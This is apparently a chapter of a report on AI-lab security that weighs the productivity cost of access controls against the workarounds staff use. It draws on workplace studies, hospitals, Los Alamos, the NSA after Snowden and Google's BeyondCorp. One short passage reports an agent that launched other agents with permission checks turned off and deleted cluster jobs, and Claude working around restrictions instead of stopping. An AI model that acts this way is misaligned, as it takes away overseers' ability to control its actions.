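Employees who stop following an official security rule may still try to protect information. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company in the US and the UK. All understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. When they thought they couldn't follow the official policy, many invented their own, which the researchers call shadow security.

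One employee was supposed to use an encrypted memory stick but didn't have one, so they used an ordinary stick and deleted the file afterwards. Deleting the file shows some concern for security, but someone else may still be able to recover the data.

| What participants reported | Number out of 118 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Security measures blocked their main task | 53 | 45% |
| Following the rules slowed their work | 47 | 40% |
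| They turned to unapproved practices when security blocked them | 43 | 36% |
| They found their own solutions because IT support or access set-up was slow | 38 | 32% |
| They wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used | 37 | 31% |
| People used colleagues' accounts because their own access took too long | 13 | 11% |
| They kept local copies of files because of problems with the remote connection | 12 | 10% |

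One participant described a new team member who waited about four months for access to the necessary systems, using other people's logins in the meantime, and left shortly after getting it. An access log would have shown the very slow request but not that someone else was using those logins.

Managers often supported these practices because they also cared more about getting the work done. In many teams the manager decided who could access what, but the three managers in the study said they had received no security training. Teams therefore developed different rules. Some employees had reported problems and felt that nobody listened, which gave them another reason to solve the next problem themselves.

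The interviewers asked about company policies and didn't press people to admit breaking them, so the true numbers may be higher. But the participants volunteered in response to a company newsletter, and people with strong feelings about security may have been more likely to reply. The percentages describe these volunteers and shouldn't be applied directly to an AI lab.

Larger samples give similar results. *Comply or die is dead* draws on 126 interviews and a survey of 1,256 employees, and identifies conflict with productive work as the main reason employees break security rules. Kirlappos's (2016) doctoral thesis, *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, which has the same main title as the earlier paper, combines 200 interviews with 2,129 survey responses from two large organisations. These studies probably share some interviews, so they aren't fully independent.

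Kirlappos and colleagues also found that people behaved securely when it took little effort. Nineteen participants gave examples, such as clearing their desks because they would have to sit somewhere else the next day. This is evidence against the view that employees break rules because they are lazy or ignorant, although some of them didn't know the policy.

### When ignoring advice is rational

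Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, went further and argued that people are often right to reject security advice. The paper is about ordinary internet users, not employees, and uses estimates instead of interviews. Everyone who follows a piece of advice spends time on it, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. As with a lab's controls, the advice is worthwhile only if its burden is smaller than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

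Checking web addresses to avoid phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into typing their passwords, can take users far more time than it saves. Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year and assumed that each victim spends ten hours sorting out the problem, which averages 2.22 minutes per user per year. Checking addresses for a minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, or 164 times the most it could save. US banks usually refunded stolen money, so users had even less reason to make the effort.

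The calculation depends on treating lost time as the main harm to users. It also leaves out any effect on criminals, who might send more phishing emails if nobody checked addresses. But it explains why someone might reasonably ignore advice that a security expert considers obviously good.

The argument applies only partly to a lab. Suppose a researcher can save two hours by copying a restricted file to a less protected folder. If her time is worth $500,000 a year, or about $250 an hour, the lab gains $500 of working time. If the copy raises the probability of a $1 billion theft by one in a million, it costs the lab an expected $1,000. The researcher gets her results sooner and bears almost none of the extra risk, so the shortcut can be rational for her even though the lab loses on balance.

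She is also unlikely to see the harm. Thousands of such copies may lead to no theft, and each time nothing happens, she learns to think the rule was unnecessary. Herley complained that security experts talk about the worst case when users care about the average one, but for model weights the worst case accounts for most of the expected loss. A lab therefore can't rely on its staff to learn from experience which rules matter.

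*More is Not the Answer* (Herley, 2014) advises security experts never to give an order they know people will disobey. A company has more power over its employees than a website has over its users, so it can punish them for breaking rules. But Kirlappos and colleagues point out that when many people break a rule, monitoring them is expensive and the company would have to discipline an unmanageable number. If 11% of the 500 researchers in the illustrative lab borrowed logins, the lab would have to discipline 55 people, probably including some it could not do without.

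### Logins in hospitals

Hospital staff have an unusually strong reason to avoid delays. Koppel, Smith, Blythe and Kothari interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers for *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, following some through their shifts. They also spoke to 19 security experts, IT workers and managers, and collected reports from medical discussion lists and earlier research. They concluded that workarounds were the norm and that hospitals often taught them as correct practice.

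| What staff did | What drove them to it |
|---|---|
| A whole unit shared one password for a medical device and taped it to the device | Staff had many passwords, each with its own rules and expiry date |
| Someone wrote the lock code on the door of an emergency supply room | A clinician who had forgotten the code would have had no access to the supplies |
| Staff covered the sensors that ended computer sessions | The system assumed that anyone out of the sensor's range had finished working |
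| The most junior member of a team kept everyone's sessions active | Sessions ended while the team was still using them |
| Clinicians left a session open for the next person as a courtesy | Logging in took time, and only some machines had a quick way to log out |
| Doctors kept private notes outside the record system | The official record didn't suit the way they worked |

One physician's dictation system ended the session after five minutes, and it took a minute to log back in. The physician estimated that logging back in took up almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day, which would mean nearly 90 logins.

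At another hospital, the record system refused a login if the user already had a session open on another computer, but didn't clearly show which one. A nurse already in sterile clothing for surgery had to take it off to find the other computer, or shout for a colleague to stop working and log her out. An AI lab could make the same mistake by limiting each engineer to one session on a cluster without showing her which machine held it.

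Permissions also didn't match the work people did. Trainee doctors moved to a new department every 30 days, so someone had to change their access just as often. After a move, a colleague might still ask a trainee about a former patient whose record the trainee could no longer open. Similarly, in a lab, a researcher who has moved to another project may be the only person who can explain an old experiment.

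One fault concerned a safety rule rather than access. The system wouldn't let clinicians end their session until they had ordered a blood thinner for certain patients, even if the patient was already taking one. Clinicians ordered a second dose, which could have been lethal, and then logged in again to cancel it. The designers had made the rule compulsory without allowing for cases where following it was dangerous.

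The workarounds caused harm too. Some doctors ordered medication for the wrong patient because a colleague had left a different patient's record open. A technician used a physician's PIN to create fake patient reports. Hospitals have login rules to prevent cases like these, but a poorly designed rule can leave patients at risk because staff work around it.

The study doesn't report how often each workaround occurred, so it is better evidence of causes than of frequency. But it found behaviour that wouldn't show up in a log. When six nurses use one login, the log records all their activity under one nurse's name.

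### Workarounds in engineering

Engineers have even more ways around access controls than hospital staff, because they often run the systems that enforce them. Four kinds of workaround are common or easy to foresee.

Colleagues may share a login or an access key. Kirlappos found that trust between colleagues can take priority over security, and refusing to help a teammate before a deadline may feel unfriendly. If a lab allows 20 people to copy the weights and each shares a login with one person who isn't on the approved list, 40 people have access, though the list still has 20 names. At a 0.1% yearly risk per person, the chance of at least one leak in a year rises from about 2% to 4%. Shared logins also undermine two-party authorisation, since one person with two logins can approve her own request.

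Some people ask for a broad role so that they won't have to ask again. If a researcher expects to need four folders over the next month and each request takes her 1.75 hours, requesting a single role that covers all four saves her 5.25 hours. The role may also cover 200 folders she will never open. This kind of over-access is familiar to banks, and it looks legitimate in the records because someone approved it.

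The people who fix access problems have a similar incentive, because users complain immediately when they have too little access but have no reason to complain when they have too much. Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017), in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, studied what administrators do when a system wrongly refuses someone access. In about 38% of cases, the fix introduced a security mistake. Administrators often granted more access than necessary, in many cases because they tried one setting after another until something worked.

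*Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou) identifies uninformative log messages in software as one of the main causes of administrators granting more access than needed. If the log shows only that the system denied access, and not which permission was missing, the administrator has to guess what to grant. With a deadline approaching, a broad permission seems safest to her.

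Staff may also copy data somewhere less protected, like the employees who kept local files because the network was slow. This can defeat just-in-time access, because permission to open a checkpoint may expire after eight hours, but a copy in another folder stays until someone deletes it. A copied chart or spreadsheet of results may also reveal a secret training method to people outside its compartment.

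Finally, a temporary exception can become permanent. A lab might open a network connection for an urgent experiment and forget to close it. If it grants five exceptions a week and never removes half of them, after a year it will have 130 old ones that nobody approved as a group, though each may have been reasonable when it was granted.

Broad access can be hard to withdraw once people expect it, as universities show. EdScoop's *Universities still granting admin privileges to all employees, survey finds* covers a survey of 59 university IT staff. In both 2017 and 2022, about 30% of respondents said their institutions automatically gave every employee administrator rights. By 2022, more respondents planned to tighten the rules, but they were also more worried about how colleagues, especially academics, would react. The sample was small, and administrator rights on an office computer are much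 less dangerous than access to a training cluster.

Public first-hand accounts of these workarounds from AI labs are rare. Somebody at xAI bypassed the review process for Grok's prompt, but the company did not suggest in its account that slow reviews were the reason. Because of outdated instructions, the agent that deleted jobs on an Anthropic cluster had started other agents with permission checks turned off. The instructions resemble an old exception that nobody removed, though Anthropic hasn't explained why they existed.

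The other kinds of workaround are plausible in AI labs, but the evidence for them comes from elsewhere. One person complained that OpenAI's secret projects left them with access to either everything or nothing, and that gave people a reason to ask for broad access. The complaint doesn't show that anyone asked for more than they needed, or shared secrets with a colleague who wasn't cleared. AI models can also work around restrictions, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did this instead of stopping.

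### How avoidance makes a control look cheap

In the illustrative lab, researchers make 400 manual access requests a week and lose 700 hours. Suppose the approval wait doubles from three hours to six, and researchers lose 3.25 hours per request instead of 1.75. If they kept making every request, they would lose 1,300 hours a week. But if they replaced half of the requests by borrowing logins or using old copies, the log would show 200 requests and 650 lost hours, and the slower process would appear to save 50 hours a week.

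The workarounds also take time. If each of the 200 takes half an hour, the lab actually loses 750 hours, not 650. It also gets less protection, because approvers no longer review half of the access they should. If the lab later blocks the workarounds without speeding up approvals, the loss will rise to 1,300 hours, and managers may wrongly blame the block for the whole increase.

A lab that compares controls by their measured delay can therefore choose the wrong one. Suppose one control causes 300 hours of delay a week and everyone follows it, while another causes only 100 hours because most people avoid it. The second looks three times as efficient, but mostly because it is easy to avoid.

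How much protection is lost to workarounds depends on the threat. If people bypass a control against accidental deletion 10% of the time, it may still prevent about 90% of the accidents. But a thief can look for the weakest point, such as the one copy of a checkpoint left in an open folder when nine others are in secure storage. Widespread workarounds also make theft harder to detect, because an unusual login may come from a colleague bypassing a control to meet a deadline.

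People may make few access requests because their normal permissions suit their work, or because they are working around the controls. An organisation needs evidence from outside the approval system to tell which.

### Signals an organisation can count

A lab can start by counting the exception requests for each control and the exceptions still open past their intended end date. Many requests for the same exception suggest that the rule doesn't fit the work. A sudden fall is harder to interpret. If requests drop from 40 a month to 10 after the lab introduces a longer form, the form may have discouraged unnecessary requests or pushed people into workarounds.

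Override rates are useful for the same reason, as the Norwegian hospital logs showed. The lab should calculate them per task or per person, since a team that doubles in size will probably use twice as many overrides. It can also track the share of requests for a broad role when a narrow one exists. It can count the requests that people withdraw before getting an answer, since someone who withdraws a request after five hours may have found another way to get access.

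Other signals come from comparing records. A login active on two distant computers at once may belong to two people. If a new employee starts contributing to a project three weeks before she gets her own access, somebody should ask how she has been working. Searching for restricted files outside their approved storage can find copies that don't appear in any access log. Each signal can have an innocent explanation, such as a long automated job still running after an engineer goes home.

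Anonymous surveys can cover what the records don't show. A lab could ask staff whether they have used someone else's access in the past month, and which rule they would most like to change. Kirlappos and colleagues promised participants that the company would see only combined results, which probably made people more willing to talk. The researchers also warn that a lack of complaints doesn't mean security is working as intended.

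If a lab punishes teams for requesting many exceptions, it will probably record fewer requests, because engineers who expect trouble for asking have a good reason to borrow a login instead.

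## What strict access has cost nuclear laboratories and intelligence agencies

Nuclear weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies accept stricter access rules than almost any company, because their secrets could help a hostile state build a bomb or escape surveillance. They also employ many scientists and engineers, and government auditors have examined some of their worst failures in detail. But the auditors mostly checked whether controls were in place and rarely measured how much work the controls delayed.

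### The Los Alamos shutdown

In the summer of 2004, staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs and maintains US nuclear weapons, reported two classified computer disks missing. A laser also partially blinded a student who wasn't wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover it up. On July 16, the director suspended all work except what was designated critical. *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes what followed.

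Managers sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk and restarted the safest first:

| Risk | Activities | Examples | When almost all resumed |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | By mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | End of August to November 2004 |
| High | 18 | Work with nuclear materials or classified disks | October 2004 to February 2005 |

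Low-risk work therefore stopped for about a month and the most sensitive work for three to seven months. A few critical activities, such as some explosive tests, continued throughout but needed special oversight until May 2005.

To restart high-risk work, a team had to assess itself, pass two further reviews and get approval from both the laboratory's director and the government's site manager. Work with classified disks also needed the approval of the Deputy Secretary of Energy. The teams found more than 3,400 safety and security problems and had to fix 430 of them before restarting.

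The Department of Energy concluded in January 2005 that the two disks had never existed. Staff had created bar codes for them, which put them in the inventory. The laboratory still had reason to worry, because it couldn't tell a stolen disk from a clerical error. An AI lab that keeps a careless list of its checkpoints could also stop work to look for a copy that never existed.

### What the shutdown cost

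Los Alamos put the cost at $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratory, calculated an upper bound of $370 million. The laboratory's operating costs were about $2 billion a year, so the two figures equal about 6% and 19% of a year's spending.

GAO explains much of the gap with a hypothetical unit whose staff cost $10,000 a day and spend 10% of their time on high-risk work. Once the unit's other work had resumed, Los Alamos would count a loss of $1,000 a day. NNSA would count the full $10,000 until the last activity restarted, because it had no way to check who was doing what. NNSA also included far more management and support costs. With those added, Los Alamos's estimate would have been about $155 million.

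GAO concluded that nobody could calculate the true cost of the shutdown. Los Alamos only began recording time spent on it in January 2005, when most work had already resumed. The laboratory said that correcting the time sheets back to October would take more than 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million. Some scientists had used the shutdown to write papers or catch up on less urgent projects, so their time wasn't all wasted, but the laboratory lost the work it considered most important. An AI lab could avoid this problem by creating a time code for security stoppages before it needs one.

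Other sites lost time too. Sandia National Laboratories couldn't build 300 neutron generators, worth $22.5 million, because they needed a component from Los Alamos. The Pantex weapons plant finished one safety analysis about three months late and another about six months late, mainly because nobody could access data on classified disks. The Air Force wasn't allowed to talk to Los Alamos about a recalled satellite part, which contributed to a four-month delay.

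Almost all of the programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005, according to their managers. They did this partly by dropping less important tests and leaving less time to analyse results. This worked because the tests went as predicted. If one had revealed a fault, the programmes would have had little time to correct it.

Exceptions also limited the damage. Los Alamos let staff ship a nuclear fuel assembly to France during the shutdown. Officials said that holding it back would have delayed the project by several years and added $1 billion to its cost, so this one exception may have saved more than the entire shutdown cost.

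### A stoppage and a steady control

Most of this money paid for stopping a laboratory suddenly, not for keeping disks safe. The laboratory stopped for safety as well as security reasons, and GAO's figures don't separate the costs of each.

The lasting change was much narrower and affected how Los Alamos stored classified disks and drives. The laboratory had more than 80,000 of them in late 2003. By March 2005 it had cut the number to 20,000, which it kept in 20 central vaults where security specialists counted them every day. It planned to get below 5,000 by moving more data to its classified network.

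GAO doesn't report how much time the vaults took from scientists. If 1,000 people each made two 15-minute trips a week, at $100 an hour, the trips would cost $2.5 million a year and take 48 years to reach the laboratory's estimate of what the shutdown cost. But a control that made the whole laboratory 1% less productive would cost $20 million a year and pass that estimate in about six years. Congress asked for an investigation of the shutdown, but a 1% loss spread over hundreds of projects could easily go unnoticed.

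The shutdown and the vaults didn't end the laboratory's security problems. In 2006, a contract employee unlawfully took classified information out of Los Alamos. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) describes this as the latest in a series of prominent incidents over almost a decade. One later theft doesn't prove that the controls failed, since they may have prevented others, but it does show that a long shutdown doesn't guarantee security afterwards.

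### The NSA after Snowden

Edward Snowden worked in Hawaii as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. By the government's count, he copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. He had been a system administrator, one of the people who maintain an organisation's computers and can often read much of what is on them.

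In June 2013, the NSA began a campaign called Secure-the-Net, which grew to 40 measures. One was a two-person rule for entering data centres and machine rooms. In August, the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, announced a plan to cut about 90% of its system administrators by automating their work.

The Defense Department's Inspector General checked the results three years later. DoD Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) was secret at first, but the government later released a version with many passages blacked out. The auditors picked seven measures that they thought mattered most for insider threats:

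| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers with different permissions | Done |
| Count the administrators and remove privileges they didn't need | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require a second login step for administrators | Partly done, but not for all high-risk users |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not done effectively |
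| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done |

The auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. A two-person rule at the door gives less protection if anyone inside can reach every machine.

In June 2015, the NSA told Congress that 34 of the 40 measures were complete. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the agency had reported some measures as complete when they were only partly finished, and had sometimes documented the work after declaring it done. Government Executive (2017) also highlighted the lack of a strategy and a detailed plan.

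Before Snowden's leak, the NSA didn't know how many people had privileged access. Officials had tracked them in a spreadsheet kept by hand, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. Between July and September 2013, the agency took privileges away from a group of users and made them reapply with a reason. This gave it a usable count, but it reported the difference between that count and its earlier, unsupported estimate as a reduction. The number of privileged users then rose steadily until at least May 2016.

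The NSA removed some people's privileges, but it couldn't show the auditors how many, and the later increase makes it doubtful that the cut lasted. The government blacked out the numbers, so outsiders can't compare them with the 90% cut that Alexander announced. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) nevertheless summarised the audit as saying that the NSA had cut the number of its administrators.

### When the urgency fades

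In the summer of 2013, many NSA staff lost their access by default and had to justify getting it back. Each later grant probably had a good reason, but nobody had to keep the total down. If a list of privileged users grows by 2% a month, it doubles in about three years. The auditors recommended that the agency regularly compare the number of privileged users with the number its work required.

A more favourable explanation would be that some of the increase came from late applicants and some from new work. In its reply, the NSA wrote that its missions shifted daily and that it also had to adapt its systems to share more with other intelligence agencies. It considered its rapid progress after the leak "a good news story". The NSA may also have cut too many privileges at first. The audit doesn't show whether it did, because it didn't measure how much work staff lost when they had fewer privileges.

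The tiers and the rules defining them lasted best. They were part of the normal process for granting access, whereas someone has to repeat a purge for its effect to last. Expiry dates would have made people keep justifying their access even if there was no further crisis, though busy approvers might have renewed everything without checking.

Some of the NSA's problems came from haste. A senior official told the auditors that the agency had put more emphasis on acting than on assessing specific risks and planning for them. The agency blamed the urgency of the situation and asked the auditors to call its approach "tactical" or "reactionary" instead. A plan might have delayed the first measures by a few weeks, but it could have defined when each measure was complete.

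### The JASON proposal to price access

In December 2004, while some high-risk work at Los Alamos was still suspended, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence, proposed a different way to decide who gets access to classified information. JASON argued in "Horizontal Integration" that the government classified information to minimise the risk of leaks, and so ignored the harm done by withholding it. "That is the wrong metric!" it wrote, in a passage quoted in Secrecy News' *JASON PANEL CALLS FOR "RADICAL CHANGE" OF CLASSIFICATION SYSTEM* (2004). The only way to remove all risk is to stop working. JASON wanted the government to decide how many secrets it could tolerate losing in a year, and then share as much as possible within that limit.

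It argued in part that people already avoided the rules. The military treated images from Predator drones in Iraq as unclassified and protected them with improvised practices. Staff underclassified documents so they could carry them between meetings. According to The Washington Times (2004), J. William Leonard, the head of the government's classification oversight office, broadly agreed with the criticism but saw a big difference between the battlefield and the Washington bureaucracy.

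*Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007) describes the proposed system in three stages. The organisation first estimates the risk of each kind of access. It then caps the risk it will accept for any one document. Finally, it limits the total expected harm by issuing a fixed number of risk tokens, which people spend whenever they open a document.

An agency can price access by multiplying the probability of a leak by the damage it would do. Suppose leaking a report would cost $10 million. If reading it on a secure screen carries a one-in-a-million chance of a leak, the price is $10. If a paper copy carries a one-in-10,000 chance, the price is $1,000. If the report would save a researcher two hours of work, worth $500, she should read it on the screen but not print it. Under a need-to-know rule, access would depend only on whether she needs the report, so she might be denied both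 the screen and the paper copy.

JASON suggested that managers hand out the tokens, partly in response to requests. Molloy and colleagues at IBM thought that employees should trade them. In their simulations, a market produced more benefit for a given amount of risk than central allocation or a conventional clearance system. They assumed that people could estimate benefits and damage reasonably well, which is the hardest part in practice.

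Critics say that nobody can calculate such risks accurately. Molloy and colleagues reply that every access system relies on guesses about risk, and that theirs at least makes the guesses explicit and limits the total risk. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks existing rules are more scientific, but the tokens limit only the estimated harm. If every estimate is ten times too low, the real expected harm can be ten times the limit. A spy might also get tokens from colleagues, and an honest employee might run out during an emergency.

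Secrecy News pointed out that JASON hadn't considered how the existing system served agencies' political and bureaucratic interests. An official may lose her job if a document she shares leaks, but nobody will blame her if someone misses a discovery because she withheld it. Prices won't change her behaviour unless the organisation also rewards her for useful sharing.

Token pricing, like letting staff take access first and auditing them later, would suit an AI lab's experiment logs much better than its model weights. A sensible price for copying the weights would be too high for anyone to pay, so the system would amount to a ban.

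### Slow computers and slow approvals

Most defence staff deal with security mainly through their office computers. Until the summer of 2023, some Navy staff at the Pentagon waited about ten minutes each morning for their computers to start. Federal News Network reports that pilot projects cut this to about 30 seconds by replacing the standard operating system setup.

Saving nine and a half minutes a day frees 2% of an eight-hour day. For the 500 researchers in the illustrative lab, that would be almost 400 hours a week, more than half the time they lose to manual access requests. This is an upper limit, since people can get coffee or talk to a colleague while the computer starts.

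Security software caused only part of the delay. The Navy's acting chief technology officer, Justin Fanelli, also blamed slow networks at some sites and years of accumulated software, including duplicate security and management tools, that no one person was responsible for as a whole. Each tool may have seemed harmless to the team that installed it. To find such problems, the Navy expanded its performance monitoring from 200 computers to 27,000.

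Surveys give a less consistent picture. Federal News Network reported that the Defense Business Board, which advises the Pentagon, had found 80% of employees "deeply dissatisfied" with government IT. Government Executive (2023) describes the same result much more mildly, as 80% of one Pentagon IT provider's customers rating their experience average or below. In a government survey that year, only about 27% of Defense Department respondents were dissatisfied with their equipment.

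*Rethinking the Endpoint* (Market Connections, 2025) found that 83% of defence respondents considered the software that protects laptops and other devices somewhat or very challenging to use, compared with 69% of all federal respondents. Only 18% of defence respondents were fully satisfied. This is market research about opinions, and a tool that is hard for administrators to run doesn't necessarily slow anyone else down.

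Getting new software approved is a separate burden. A federal system normally needs an Authorization to Operate, a formal decision that its security is acceptable. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes this process as a major barrier between the military and the best commercial technology. Reformers have tried to fix it for more than a decade. Agencies can sometimes reuse one another's approvals, but CSET found that reforms had barely changed the first half of the military process, where new commercial suppliers lost the most time.

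### How far the comparison holds for AI labs

AI labs resemble these organisations in several ways. Their technical staff build systems that often fail for unclear reasons, and their secrets may be worth billions of dollars. RAND's SL5 is meant to stop the same states that spy on weapons laboratories. Any large computing organisation could have trouble counting its privileged users, as the NSA did, and a stoppage at one AI team can delay others, as the one at Los Alamos delayed Sandia.

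An important difference between Los Alamos and an AI lab is who pays when work stops. During the shutdown, NNSA kept paying the University of California, which ran Los Alamos, and disputed only $14.3 million of the costs. An AI lab has to cover its own salaries and idle chips, and may lose customers.

An AI lab with strict access rules may also lose staff. A researcher who dislikes the rules can often join a competitor, whereas a nuclear weapons designer has few similar places to go because the United States has only three weapons laboratories. If strict rules made 25 more of the illustrative lab's 500 researchers leave each year, and replacing each one cost half a year's pay, the lab would lose $6.25 million a year, more than half of what its access system otherwise costs.

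Weapons programmes also have longer schedules. In 2005, one warhead's design review took place three months late, but the first refurbished warhead wasn't due until September 2007, so the programme's managers had time to catch up. Within weeks of launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was deciding whether to hold back its successor. A three-month stoppage at an AI lab could therefore last longer than the gap between two models. The Manhattan Project's urgency was closer to that of an AI lab, but it had no commercial rivals that could hire its scientists.

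AI researchers also depend heavily on open-source software, which outsiders constantly update. A lab on an isolated network has to bring in and check each update. If it uses 300 packages with two updates a month each, and a check takes 20 minutes, the checks take 200 hours a month, a little more than one full-time job. The lab can afford to hire for that, but a 20-minute check may miss well-hidden malicious code, and a researcher who needs a package nobody has checked still has to wait. The military's experience with software approval suggests that such waits can persist for years even when everyone agrees they are too long. In a lab, though, one management team can change the whole process.

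## Engineer productivity in zero-trust migrations at large technology firms

During the 2010s, Google rebuilt how its employees reach internal software and tried not to make them less productive. The project, BeyondCorp, was an early example of zero trust, a design in which a company checks the user and the device on every request instead of trusting people because they are on the internal network. BeyondCorp changed everyday access for the whole company, while Zero Touch Production controls changes to Google's live services. Google's staff have described BeyondCorp in unusual detail.

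### What BeyondCorp replaced

Most companies used to protect internal software by keeping it on a private office network. Computers in the office could connect directly to the servers. Employees elsewhere used a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that gave their computers the same access.

*How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) describes the problems with network access that Google had recognized by 2011. More employees were working from homes, hotels and buses, and the VPN made their work harder, especially on phones and tablets. Some contractors worked in the office but needed only a few internal resources. People also regularly brought vulnerable or compromised laptops inside the network.

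Under BeyondCorp, each company computer has a certificate, a digital credential that identifies it. Most internal applications sit behind an access proxy, a server that passes on or rejects each request. Suppose an engineer opens an internal bug tracker from a hotel. The proxy checks who she is, which computer she is using and what Google knows about that computer, such as whether it has recent security updates. If everything meets the application's requirements, the proxy passes her request on and logs it. The same checks apply at her office desk, and she doesn't need a VPN in either place.

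### Moving computers without breaking software

Google built a second network that had the final rules from the start, and moved each computer to it when that computer was ready. On the new network, a computer could reach the servers only through gateways that checked every connection. According to *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017), Google chose this approach over blocking direct access to one server after another because the blocks would have been hard to coordinate and could have interrupted people's work.

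Google first had to spend years installing the certificates and developing software to decide which network each computer joined. It ran the software in an auditing mode, compared the results with the existing assignments, and switched to the software once the two rarely differed.

Google recorded a sample of the traffic on its old network to find programs that would fail on the new one. Some were obvious, such as those that used shared file servers without strong encryption. Google moved employees' personal folders from these servers to the employees' computers, with automatic backup, and replaced many other uses of the servers with Google Drive.

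A sample can miss programs that people rarely use. If Google had recorded 1% of all connections, a program that made 100 connections would have had a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and one that made 10 would have had about a 10% chance.

Google therefore also put a simulator on employees' computers. It checked their traffic against the new network's rules and logged every connection that the new network would have blocked, while the employees kept working on the old one. Each log entry identified the computer and the service it was trying to reach. Once a computer's traffic had complied with the rules for some time, Google automatically moved the computer to the new network.

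The simulator could also enforce the rules on a single computer, so employees could test their own work under them. If something broke, they could switch the enforcement off much faster than anyone could change the network.

The failing programs needed different fixes:

| Software | How Google made it work |
|---|---|
| Web applications | Put them behind the access proxy |
| Simple command-line programs that couldn't present a certificate | Added a small program on the employee's computer that presented it for them |
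| Programs that needed one direct connection to a server | Often sent the connection through an encrypted link to an intermediate machine |
| Programs that used many connections, or needed very fast ones | Built an encrypted tunnel that reached only the necessary services |
| Design software that depended on shared file servers | Found special solutions before moving its users |

Google had an advantage because most of its heavily used internal applications already ran in a web browser. Once these were behind the proxy, Google turned on the automatic process, which moved more than half of the company's computers within a year. If a critical service still didn't work, Google sometimes opened a temporary connection to it, but only when its owners had a concrete plan to fix it.

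While Google moved only computers that had passed the test, new computers started on the old network, and employees who hadn't moved could keep creating programs that depended on it. After fixing the most common failures, Google began moving everyone by default, one site at a time, except people whose jobs required software that still didn't work.

### Helping people who got stuck

Employees received an email with a timeline before they moved, and anyone with an urgent business deadline could delay the move through a self-service web portal. Peck and colleagues don't report how many people did this, but such delays need not slow a project much. If 5% of staff each waited two more weeks, the average computer would move less than a day later.

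Google also trained some support technicians in the new system before the rest. They worked directly with teams whose software was failing and wrote down fixes for others to use.

When Google's proxy refused a request, employees often couldn't tell why, because the decision could depend on several systems. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that even an experienced engineer could need several minutes to find the cause of a single refusal, and that the proxy returned about 12 million refusal pages a day. At three minutes each, investigating them all by hand would have taken 600,000 hours a day. Many of these pages probably never interrupted an employee's work, since strangers on the internet and automated programs could also send requests to the proxy, but Google clearly still couldn't rely on people to explain the refusals.

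It added a button to the refusal page that opens a second portal. The portal repeats the request, checks each system that contributed to the decision and explains the problem in plain language, all within seconds. For example, if the engineer has to belong to a particular group, the portal names the group and links to where she can ask to join.

The explanations could also help an attacker, so Google leaves out some details depending on who is asking and from which computer. In extreme cases it only tells the person to contact support. A lab with secret projects would have the same problem, because the name of a missing permission may reveal that a project exists.

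Google employees had to switch off the browser extension that sent their traffic through the proxy when they wanted to log in to hotel Wi-Fi or change a setting on a home printer. Many new employees also kept asking for VPN access because they had needed it in earlier jobs, so Google began explaining BeyondCorp at orientation.

### What the support figures can show

Peck and colleagues report that BeyondCorp at first accounted for 0.8% of the issues that Google's support staff handled, and later for 0.3%. They attribute the drop to better documentation, training, messages and rollout methods. They also report that BeyondCorp caused 30% fewer support issues than similar large IT changes at Google.

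The numbers are low, but support issues are a poor measure of engineering output. Suppose a help desk handles 10,000 issues a month, and 30 of them concern the new network. If each takes two hours, employees lose 60 hours. If another 1,500 people solve their problems through a portal in ten minutes each, they lose 250 hours that the help desk doesn't record. The portal may save a lot of time compared with asking for help, but it also makes the support figures understate the time employees lose.

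Google first moved the computers it had already found to be ready, so they should have caused few problems. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall in support load, because the load fell even as Google moved larger groups and riskier work. The comparison with other IT changes is harder to assess, since Peck and colleagues don't name those changes or say how many people they affected.

In *Migrating to BeyondCorp*, Peck and colleagues claim, on the basis of "rough estimates", that the productivity gains from easier remote work easily outweighed the cost of implementing BeyondCorp, but they don't publish the calculation. Tishbi and colleagues also say that employees became more productive, again without figures. All of them worked at Google, which sells related security products, and Peck and two of the three co-authors worked in or with the teams that managed such changes. They had good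 access to the facts, but they also had reason to present the project as a success.

The claim is still plausible, because the old VPN was a burden. Suppose a company has 50,000 employees, half of whom spend three minutes a day connecting to a VPN. Removing it would save 1,250 hours a day, the work of about 156 full-time staff. But most of that gain comes from getting rid of an inconvenient tool, so it doesn't show that checking every request makes people more productive, or that a company with no VPN to remove would gain anything.

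The new system can also fail, and every request depends on it. Tishbi and colleagues warn that productivity suffers when these services work poorly, and that unreliable data about people and devices leads to wrong access decisions. In the company of 50,000, an outage that stopped everyone's work for an hour would cancel the time saved over 40 working days by removing the VPN.

Google's figures are therefore good evidence that a company can change its network for tens of thousands of people without overwhelming its support staff, but weak evidence about how engineers' output changed.

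### Microsoft's change of plan

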